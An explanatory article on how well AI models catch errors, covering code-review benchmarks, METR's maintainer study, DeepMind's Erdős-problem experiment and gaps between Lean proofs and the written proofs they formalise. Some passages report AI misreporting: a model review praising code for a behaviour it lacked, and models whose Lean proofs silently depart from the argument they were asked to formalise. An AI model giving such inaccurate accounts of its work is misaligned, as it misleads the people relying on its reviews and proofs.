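One of KatanaLarp's examples is harder to excuse. The models wrote a function that copies a database table to a file but loads the whole table into memory first. A table of 500 million rows, at about a kilobyte each, would need roughly 500 gigabytes of memory and crash most servers. Knowing the table's size requires context. But a review praised the code for reading the rows a few at a time, which it did not do. The model could have avoided that error by checking the code, without knowing anything about the table.

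A human reviewer may not know how many clients there will be either. KatanaLarp imagines an engineer with twenty years of late-night emergency calls who sees a retry function and immediately asks where the jitter is. The engineer has learned which unknown facts to ask about, which is closer to judgement than to knowledge. A model could do something similar by warning that customers will pay twice if more than one copy of the scheduler runs. The models could evidently have written this warning, since they wrote its equivalent as soon as someone asked.

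The post's main claim is that models always succeed when asked what could break in production, a question anyone could ask about any program. But the questions it quotes are much more specific, and whoever wrote them already knew the answer.

### The same question about sound code

A model that answers every worrying question by describing a disaster would also score 100% on KatanaLarp's test. To rule this out, someone would have to ask the same question about code without the fault. For the retry function, a tester could easily add jitter, ask again what happens when 1,000 clients arrive at once, and count how often the model still predicts a thundering herd. The post describes no such control, so its 100% measures recall but not precision.

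The models' answers showed detailed knowledge of the thundering herd problem, calculating its effect and proposing the right remedy. But the answers don't show whether the models can tell a program that has the problem from one that doesn't, because a model could give much the same explanation about code that already has jitter.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, came closer to the missing control, though they did not repeat KatanaLarp's test. They used more than 700 short programming exercises, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked five models whether the code met the stated requirement. In some trials the model only had to answer yes or no, while in others it also had to explain any fault, or explain and fix it.

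GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when it was also asked to explain and fix what was wrong. On one set of exercises, when asked only the plain question, it accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones. With the longer prompt, it accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones, or 87.9% of them. A test using only faulty programs, like KatanaLarp's test of the pointed questions, would have made the longer prompt look nearly perfect.

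The effect was weaker in some newer models. On another set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted 2.4% of faulty programs when it gave only a verdict and 0.6% when it also had to explain the verdict and offer a fix. Its wrongful rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. One small open model, Mistral Small 3.1, rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict. These were simple exercises, and asking for a fix differs from asking a pointed question, so the figures can't be applied to KatanaLarp's models. But they do show that a prompt can make a critic catch more errors simply by making it object more often.

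Jin and Chen also sorted models' reasons for rejecting correct code. Their categories include unstated requirements, unusual inputs that weren't in the task description, and inefficiency when nobody had asked for speed. By that standard, objecting to the table export because it might one day have to handle 500 million rows would be a false alarm, but KatanaLarp would have counted it as a success. Both verdicts are reasonable, since they depend on how big the table will be.

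Adding more reviewers does not necessarily correct a readiness to agree. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a serious security flaw. A single practical test finally showed that the flaw did not exist. Kamoi and colleagues likewise found that self-correction worked when the feedback came from outside the model. Many of KatanaLarp's questions could also be settled by testing, such as running the retry function with 1,000 simulated clients or starting two copies of the scheduler.

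Somebody still has to think of the question, and KatanaLarp argues that a programmer experienced enough to ask about a thundering herd would have noticed the missing jitter anyway. But an experienced programmer can write the question once, and a firm can then include it whenever a model reviews a scheduler. In the handbook *Code Complete*, which the post cites, Steve McConnell notes that reviewers can find more defects when each takes a particular point of view, such as the customer's. A standing list of questions would bring some of the programmer's experience into every review, but it would also cause a false alarm each time a model reported double payments in a system that only ever runs one copy.

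## Code that passes its tests and that maintainers refuse

Anyone can propose a change to most open-source projects. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the proposal and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. Most projects also have automatic tests. A maintainer may not want a change even if it passes every test, because somebody will have to read and extend that code for years.

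In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers refuse code written by language models even though it passes its tests.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks each pair a real problem report, called an issue, with tests that a correct fix should pass. METR took fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of these fixes, for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each fix.

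The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. They rated the average human fix as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these refusals were probably over small points. METR treated 68% as the realistic ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ 0.68.

Suppose a model attempts 100 issues, 60 of its changes pass the tests, and maintainers accept 34. (METR counted changes that failed the tests as refused.) The adjustment raises the acceptance rate from 34% to 50% but leaves the test score at 60%, because all the human fixes pass the tests. The gap between the test score and the acceptance rate shrinks from 26 points to 10.

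The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

The adjustment is rough, since 47 fixes are a small sample and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. A raw 34% would be adjusted to 59% if the true figure were 58%, and to 44% if it were 78%. Some maintainers may also have recognised fixes that their project had merged and judged them more leniently. In that case, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

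METR also expressed the difference in terms of how long the tasks take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but on tasks of about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks vary little in length, but it is confident that the tests give a much higher figure.

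### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers' main reason for each refusal was that the change did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was too poor in quality. The late-fee program can illustrate all three. Suppose a borrower complains about paying a quarter for a book returned on its due date, and the test checks only that the program no longer charges for such a book.

One model adds a line that returns zero when the two dates are the same. The test passes, but the fee for a book one day late is still 50 cents instead of 25. This is an intent error because the change doesn't do what the borrower and the librarian wanted. A critic could catch it without asking either of them, because the comment at the top of the program gives the fee as 25 cents a day.

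Another model removes the extra day correctly but also gives `day_number` a clearer name. The library's reservation program still uses the old name, so it crashes. This is a context error if the critic sees only the changed file, but an internal error if it can see the whole project, because the two files plainly contradict each other.

A third model corrects the fee by writing forty lines of date arithmetic, when deleting "+ 1" would have been enough. It also names its variables in a style that the library's programmers avoid. The naming is a context error, at least if nobody has written the rule down. The forty lines are closer to a judgement error, because they do no harm today but will make more work for whoever has to change them later.

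Poor quality became a more prominent reason for rejection as the models improved. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's changes passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. The adjusted gap also varied by project, from about 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest were each represented by only one maintainer, so their results may reflect that person's standards as well as the project's.

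METR does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards, and that newer models might do better. On the other hand, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier than usual.

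These changes passed a test suite, which can check only what somebody wrote a test for. A language model can also read the project's style guide, notice unnecessary code and look for other uses of a renamed function. Other researchers have tested how many of a human reviewer's objections a model would raise.

### How many of the reviewers' points a model makes

The lowest figure comes from GPT-4 Turbo, an old model. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made on open-source projects and asked the model to review the same files. It made the same suggestion in 10% of cases, or 23% including cases where it raised the same type of problem but proposed something different or vaguer.

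Missing context explains only some of those misses. In one change, a programmer replaced a value of type "Time" with one of type "Duration" but left the word "TIME" at the end of its name. The reviewer asked for the name to match the new type. GPT-4 Turbo was given the line but recommended nothing. The share of matches was low for every major category of suggestion, and it fell further when the researchers gave the model all the files in a change instead of one.

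Newer review tools did better on a stricter benchmark. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used 234 comments by human reviewers on 184 proposed changes. For each comment, a language model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed once the programmer had dealt with the comment. Each tool then reviewed the original changes, a separate coding agent revised the code according to the review, and the researchers ran the tests. The revised code passed 32.1% of the tests after review by Claude Code, 24.8% after Devin, 23.1% after PR-Agent and 20.1% after Codex. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four tools' reviews led to a pass.

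These percentages understate how often the tools flagged the same problems as human reviewers, because passing a test also requires the right fix. In one project, a programmer limited some text fields to 200 characters, and the reviewer wanted a type of field with no such limit. Claude Code also flagged the limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it, so the revised code failed the test. Like this one, most of the tests (82%) check the code's text instead of running it. On the tests that do run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%.

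Success also depended on what the comment was about. The tools did best on functional correctness and robustness (handling unusual inputs). They did poorly on design and documentation, and on maintainability (how easy the code is to read and change) they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. In one maintainability comment, a reviewer asked a programmer to detect a particular environment the way the rest of the project did. Both ways worked, so only someone who knew the existing code would have seen a reason to object.

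Two annotators read 92 of the tools' other comments, from six of the changes, and judged 84% useful. So a tool can score low here and still write good reviews by raising valid points that the human reviewers didn't make.

A bug that somebody later had to fix is a firmer standard than a reviewer's comment. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known defects to the changes that introduced them and asked models to review those changes. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Both wrote a review, then criticised and revised it. GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects but 27.0% of the medium-severity ones.

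Some of the two thirds of bugs that the models missed may not have been visible to them, even though Pereira and colleagues had removed defects that seemed to need outside context. A language model did this filtering by looking at the later fix. A fault that is obvious once someone has corrected it can be much harder to spot in the original change, among everything else that the change did.

The choice of model probably explains much of the difference between "a third" and "most". In the software-factory study by Yang and colleagues, half of the bugs were, like the defects in *CR-Bench-v2*, discovered only after merging. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of that half, almost exactly its score on *CR-Bench-v2*, while Claude Opus 5 found 64.2%. The methods differ, so the close match may be a coincidence. Over the whole software-factory benchmark, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, while Claude Opus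 4.6, which is about five months older, caught only 47.7%.

### With and without the rest of the project

If many misses come from missing context, giving the reviewer the whole project should help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, tested this on 200 changes from 50 projects in ten programming languages. In one set-up the model saw the changed code with the title and description of the change. In another it worked as an agent inside Claude Code and could search the project for more. The results for two of the models were:

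| Model and set-up | Comments per piece of changed code | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 2.35 | 47.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2, searching the project | 0.11 | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no search | 1.72 | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, searching the project | 0.09 | 10.1% | 39.9% |

Searching appears to have made recall much worse, but the agents also made only about a twentieth as many comments, which limited how many problems they could find, whatever they had read. GPT-5.2 was also working inside a tool that another company had built. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how readily each set-up comments than of the value of context.

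The researchers also had engineers label how much of the project a reviewer would need to see to make each point. Without searching, GPT-5.2 made 50.7% of the points labelled as needing only the changed lines and 42.9% of those labelled as needing the whole project. It may have guessed at problems it couldn't confirm, which would fit its precision of 7%. The labels may also overstate how much context a reviewer needs. Models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 1,114 of the 1,505 reference comments, which engineers then checked, so these percentages don't measure how many of human reviewers' points GPT-5.2 made.

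The software-factory study gives clearer evidence that context matters, because every agent in it could search the project. The odds of catching a bug were still 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 changes from two very large collections of private code at one company, where performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the public projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. That difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models may also have seen some of the public projects in training, but they could not have seen the private code.

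The agents usually found the right file, even when they missed the bug. Across six leading models, they opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Evidently, a reviewer with access to a project may still not recognise which fact about it makes a line wrong.

### House rules, and whether to make the change at all

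If a project writes down its conventions, a critic ought to be able to check for errors that would otherwise take context to catch. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested how much this helps, using 25 proposed changes that broke project rules and five that did not. Two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Haiku and Sonnet, tried to repair the changes, either alone or with a review from GitHub Copilot, which could read the maintainers' instructions and contributor guides.

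Copilot's review made no significant difference. With Haiku, 17 runs succeeded only with the review and 9 only without it. With Sonnet, the counts were 8 and 12. On the five sound changes, both models followed Copilot's comments and made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. Another workflow gave the models external feedback on the rule violations and raised the repair rate for both.

Copilot did a general review, and the researchers added no review instructions of their own. The result resembles KatanaLarp's, where models missed failures in a general review but described them when asked a specific question. A rule in a contributor guide may do little until somebody tells the reviewer to check the code against it. But the comparison included only 25 faulty changes, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

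Models seem better at choosing between two versions of the same code, but the evidence is weak. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed two models 146 pairs, each with the original code and a tidier version that did the same thing. ChatGPT 5-mini preferred the tidier version in 91.8% of pairs and LLaMA 4 Scout in 82.9%, which the researchers counted as agreement with human reviewers. But the tidier version was always the right answer and always came second, so a program that always chose the second version would have scored 100%. The researchers traced some of the disagreements to missing context, and found both models' reasoning about maintainability fragile.

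Maintainers also ask whether a change is needed at all. A project may not want even a well-written feature, because the maintainers would have to support it. None of these studies measures how often models raise this objection, and several could not have done so. Crupi and colleagues and the software-factory study used only changes that a project had eventually merged, so a reviewer who recommended refusing one outright could never have been right. Zhang and colleagues built their tests from review comments and kept only concerns that a test could verify, which excluded the objection that a project doesn't want the change. METR's maintainers were judging fixes for problems that their projects had already decided to solve.

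### Bugs that human reviewers let through

So far human reviewers have set the standard, but they also miss many bugs. In the software-factory study, half of the bugs had passed the project's own review and were found only after merging. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of these in its first five comments, and 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging. Bugs that people miss are thus harder for the model too, though it found most of them.

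People did better than the agents on maintainability but worse on severe bugs and reliability. Together, the human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 caught 82.1% of the bugs. However, the researchers chose the bugs so that people had caught about half of them, so the combined figure depends on that choice and would differ in a project with stricter or laxer reviewers.

Combining model and human review may also catch fewer problems than the sum of what each catches alone. Crupi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tufano and others, in which 29 professional developers reviewed code. Those who started from a model's review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

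Some of the bugs that models found require a reader to work out what the code is for. Even GPT-4 Turbo caught one that human reviewers had missed. A programmer wanted to shorten two long text lists, one of the web domains that a program had renewed and the other of those it had failed to renew. The code checked the length of the second list but stored the shortened version under the name of the first. Each line was valid by itself, so finding the mistake required understanding that the two blocks of code were supposed to do the same job on different lists.

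Codex found a similar fault in software for building chat programs. A function was meant to check whether a keyboard layout was valid, but it read the first row before checking that one existed. Some invalid layouts would make it crash instead of reporting them as invalid. The human reviewer had spotted this with one example, and Codex listed two more kinds of input that would cause the crash.

Claude Opus 5 sometimes collected the missing context itself. One change affected yt-dlp, a video downloader that has to read pages on other companies' websites. Whether the new code worked depended on what those pages looked like, which a reviewer couldn't learn from the project alone. The model retrieved about 25 archived pages, ran the code on some of them, and reported that the code could identify the video on only two of nine livestream pages. In another project, it installed the necessary development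 tools and built a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

These would be context errors for a critic that only reads, but the model found them by experiment. Such experiments were rare, as running code made up only about 8% of the agents' steps and less than 10% even for Claude Opus 5. The researchers had restricted internet access and found no cheating when they audited the runs, but the yt-dlp case shows that an agent could still reach at least one outside site.

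Finding security flaws also tests comprehension. A program with a flaw in its access rules may work correctly for legitimate users and pass ordinary tests, so a reviewer has to consider which requests it should refuse. In a separate study of such flaws, Yang and colleagues gave models 265 real code changes that had each introduced one. Claude Opus 5.5 found 196 of the flaws (74.0%), and Claude Sonnet 5 found 157 (59.2%).

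A comment that contradicts the code can help a critic find an error, as in the late-fee program, where the comment exposes the extra day, but it can also mislead the critic. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else. All the models in that comparison approved the condition. Yang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced trust in the author's account of the code. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

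## Proofs that are valid but answer the wrong question

A critic that reviews code often can't see everything the code has to fit. Reviewing a proof can pose a similar problem, even though each step should follow from earlier steps or published theorems. A proof can be valid at every step and still answer the wrong question, which in Boehm's terms means building the product right without building the right product. Google DeepMind counted how often this happened in a December 2025 experiment.

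### Aletheia and 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom had trouble tracking which ones had been solved, so in 2023 he listed them on a website (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A problem listed as open may have been solved long ago, because the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

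From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, uses a component called the verifier to judge whether the argument holds up, and revises the solution. The researchers relied on the verifier as a filter because they did not have enough experts to read 700 answers.

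The verifier passed 212 answers, and mathematicians then graded them. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was too open-ended to have a definite answer. They sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Valid for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

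Under some reading of the question, 63 answers were valid, but 50 of those (79%) answered the wrong question. Of the 13 that answered the right one, eight addressed problems that already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, though three solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none was substantial enough for a research paper.

Aletheia could have misread only a minority of the problems, even though 79% of its valid proofs answered the wrong question. A misread problem is often easier than the real one, so misreadings are overrepresented among the valid proofs. Suppose Aletheia had misread 70 of the 700 problems and found valid proofs for 50 of those, along with 13 of the other 630. Then 50 of its 63 valid proofs, or 79%, would have answered the wrong question.

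Most of the answers the verifier passed were mathematically wrong. Of the 187 that failed to solve the intended problem, 137 had a fundamental flaw in the mathematics. Some of these may have been knowledge errors, such as relying on a theorem that doesn't apply, but a critic can find a broken step without outside context or knowledge of anyone's intentions. These errors were also the hardest for this verifier to catch, since Aletheia had already had the chance to revise anything it flagged. The verifier's recall is unknown because the mathematicians graded only the answers it passed. Most of the first graders were working quickly outside their own specialities, so a few of the grades may be wrong.

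Feng and colleagues traced most of the misreadings to terms with more than one accepted meaning. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for two ways of combining sequences, one based on pairs of numbers that add up to *n* and the other on pairs that multiply to *n*. Bloom's website explains which conventions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. The answers were intent errors, but missing context caused many of them. If someone had pasted in the site's definitions, those misreadings would have plainly contradicted the definitions, and a critic could have found the contradiction.

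The researchers spent the most time on the last step, checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. During this step, their count of successes fell substantially, to 13, and their count of new solutions fell from as many as nine to five.

Tests of newer models don't show whether this kind of misreading has become rarer. *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, and the others solved none. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. Neither figure counts valid proofs that answered the wrong question.

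### A condition missing from a 1995 paper

In some cases the problem itself was misstated, so the website's definitions would not have helped. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them. If a finite graph can be coloured with only a few colours, at least one colour covers a large share of the points, and those points form a large independent set.

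Erdős asked whether an infinite graph could need a huge number of colours even though every finite part of it contains a large independent set. The number he had in mind was ℵ₁, the smallest infinity bigger than that of the counting numbers. In a stronger version of the problem, the independent set must always contain at least some fixed fraction of the points. An internal DeepMind model, not Aletheia itself, answered this version as follows:

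1. Take a very long ordered list of items. Make a point for every pair (x, y) in which x comes before y, and draw a line from (x, y) to (y, z) whenever one pair ends with the item that begins the other.
2. Choose any *n* of these points. Toss a coin for each item that appears in them, and keep a pair if its first item came up heads and its second came up tails.
3. Each pair has a one in four chance of surviving, so *n*/4 pairs survive on average. Some outcome of the tosses must therefore keep at least *n*/4.
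4. No line joins two surviving pairs, because the item they shared would have to be both heads and tails.

For example, take the points (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (1, 3), and suppose that 1 and 3 come up heads while 2 and 4 come up tails. Then (1, 2) and (3, 4) survive, and no line joins them.

Every finite part of this graph therefore has an independent set containing at least a quarter of its points. To make the whole graph need ℵ₁ colours, the model used a list with 2^ℵ₁ items, which is more than ℵ₁. One step was invalid, and the researchers repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. The resulting graph has more than ℵ₁ points, but Erdős wanted exactly ℵ₁. He included that condition in a 1982 paper with two colleagues and in one of his 1995 papers, but left it out of another 1995 paper. The website accurately copied the incomplete version.

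A critic with only the website's wording could not have noticed the omission, because the wording is clear and the repaired proof answers the question as written. But the site cites the two papers with the correct statement, so a critic that looked them up could have compared the versions. The 1982 paper also contains essentially the same argument as the model's. Its authors are unlikely to have posed a question they had just answered, which is another hint that they meant something harder. DeepMind's team learned of the omission only by consulting outside experts.

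Problem 124 had a similar fault. Erdős stated it in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and without that condition the answer follows from a known result. An AI system found that solution within hours. A quick solution to a problem open for decades is a reason to check the wording, but speed isn't a reliable test, since the argument for problem 75 was not trivial.

### Problem 728 and what Erdős must have meant

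For problem 728, people had to work out the correct version themselves. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where the factorial *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × n.

Without some limit on a and b, the gap can be as large as you like. If b equals n, both expressions become a! × n!, so the first always divides the second. With n = 10, b = 10 and a = 1,000, the gap is 1,000. Erdős presumably did not want that answer, but the website's statement of the problem left his intent unclear.

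*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof that resolved one version of the problem. Kevin Barreto announced it on 4 January 2026, having obtained it using GPT-5.2 Pro, which supplied an argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle, which turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. Participants in the site's forum discussed what Erdős must have meant and concluded that the proof was only a partial result.

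The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to the version the forum had chosen. Its answer was yes, and Aristotle produced a new formal proof on 6 January. In the version Sothanaphan writes up, a and b must both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for some ε between 0 and ½, which rules out the trick of setting b = n. The proof shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many choices of a, b and n give a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

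The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously by AI", in the spirit of the question as the website's community had reconstructed it. The models did the mathematics after people had decided what the question was. Both proofs had passed a mechanical check, so the check could not show which one answered Erdős's question. Once Barreto had given the forum's version to GPT-5.2 Pro, it and Aristotle proved it in about a day.

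### What a formal proof checker guarantees

The program that checked those proofs is called Lean. To use it, someone writes both the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a part of the program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bug itself, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, whether a careful person or an unreliable model wrote the proof. This makes Lean about as good as a critic can be at catching errors within a proof.

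Feng and colleagues did not rely on Lean for their 700 problems, partly because only a tiny proportion of research mathematics has been written in its language. They also point out that many problems in Bloom's collection are flawed if taken literally, so an expert would still have to decide whether a formally verified proof addressed the intended problem.

The kernel can check only the formal text. In the survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including Tao (2026), stress that the kernel's acceptance of a proof does not establish that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, or that the result is new or important.

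Suppose a programmer fixes the extra day in the late-fee program but deletes the part that stops fees from going below zero, so the library now pays 50 cents to anyone who returns a book two days early. The librarian asks a model to prove in Lean that early returns are free. The model represents the dates as natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The fee for an early return is therefore zero, and the kernel accepts the proof. The formal statement is true, but it doesn't describe the actual program, where subtraction can give a negative number and the library still pays for early returns.

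### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time is one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of such a breakdown, with a paper and a Lean version. OpenAI describes the Lean files in its repository as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They object that Lean's acceptance therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct, and they explicitly leave open whether it is.

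One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which involves an operation, N, that measures how fast a function F changes in one fixed direction, and the reverse operation, N⁻¹. The lemma uses the size of F's derivatives to limit the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order *m*. The written version uses F's derivatives up to order *m* + 4, while the Lean version needs them up to order *m* + 5.

Both versions treat F as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a wave of frequency *k*, the written version works roughly like this:

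- Bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of F limit the wave's size to about 1/*k*^(*m*+4).
- Reversing N can multiply that by about *k*, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by about *k*^*m*, which leaves 1/*k*³.
- The waves vary in two dimensions, so there are about *k* of them near frequency *k*. Together they contribute about 1/*k*², and the total over all frequencies is finite.

With *m* + 5 derivatives, each wave contributes at most about 1/*k*⁴, and the total is again finite. From this outline, the written estimate looks sound, and the Lean version only assumes more than it needs to. But Lean has checked only the version with *m* + 5. A second mismatch, in a bound on how pressure acts in the fluid, is more serious. The Lean proof uses a different method to reach a different inequality, and the two inequalities are hard to compare.

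Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, which narrows the dispute. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) call a formal version statement-faithful if it establishes the same claim as the original, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's argument. A statement-faithful version is enough for someone who only wants to know whether fluids can break down this way, but a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 as written needs an argument-faithful one. OpenAI's phrase "the results presented in" could be read as claiming only statement-faithfulness, though a reader could easily take it to mean that Lean had checked the whole paper.

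Bastounis and colleagues show the danger with a school-level example. A user wanted to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the proof did not show that the user's argument was correct.

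This happens because, in the usual procedure, the model revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check how closely that proof follows the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can get a proof accepted only by departing from it.

A language model can also help find such mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about Lemma 8.6 and asked for any discrepancies, it identified the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes. It found the different pressure bound about as quickly. These questions were leading, since the researchers had named the place and said they suspected a mistranslation. As with KatanaLarp's questions about code, the test would have been more informative if they had also asked about a lemma whose Lean translation was faithful.

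The paper also shows that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so no algorithm can produce a faithful translation of every possible text. This limit applies to the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a checker that is right about nearly all the papers people actually write.

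### Conventions that specialists leave out

Missing conventions can also make a critic reject a sound proof. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested critics on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 flawed.

Sun's critic was an agent that divided each proof into small steps. For each step, it had to write out the reasoning in more detail and list what the step relied on, separating facts stated in the proof from outside theorems. It accepted a proof only if it could verify every step. Sun compared it with simpler uses of OpenAI's models, averaging three runs of each. To get credit for rejecting a flawed proof, a critic had to identify a step that was wrong.

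| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent and the critic that read one sentence at a time each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The agent caught every flawed proof but rejected one more valid proof than the critic did. With so few proofs, this difference could be chance.

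According to Sun, all three of the agent's false alarms came from unstated conventions. One involved a valid proof about a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group, a mathematical object used to study symmetry. Specialists take it for granted that such a subgroup is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, but the general definition does not guarantee this. The agent noticed the gap and did not assume linearity, because the text had not stated it, so it could not verify the proof.

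The other two were proofs for the same problem, and both divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem only required the matrix to be positive semidefinite, so those entries could be zero. The agent's objection was correct by the definition alone, but the experts assumed that the entries would be positive, as they usually are in practice.

The agent accepted the proof about subgroups once Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's original conditions. This fits the explanation that the agent had lacked a convention, but a reference solution provides much more than the convention. A better test would have been to add only one sentence saying that the subgroup was linear.

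The 21 proofs may no longer be a hard test. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all of them correctly when asked to find any flaws or gaps. Sun suspects Gemini had learned from public discussion of these problems. The other models could have done so too, although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct contact with that discussion.

### Trying to catch a misreading

Eigner and colleagues propose listing the possible readings of a claim before running any check. A model writes down each ambiguity and chooses a reading by a rule fixed in advance, so it can't pick whichever is easiest to prove. If one reading could be true while another is false, the model checks them separately, and a person decides afterwards which one the author meant.

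In a test on 21 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was given two short claims. One was that the maximum of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The model's output distinguished two readings, one in which 0.37 is exact and one in which it is rounded. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Lean and the Wolfram Language both refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both.

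Eigner and colleagues call this an illustration, not an evaluation. The model had proposed both claims, and each contained a typical ambiguity. It also wrote the formal versions of the claims for all three programs, so if it had misread a claim in the same way each time, the programs would have given matching results for the wrong claim.

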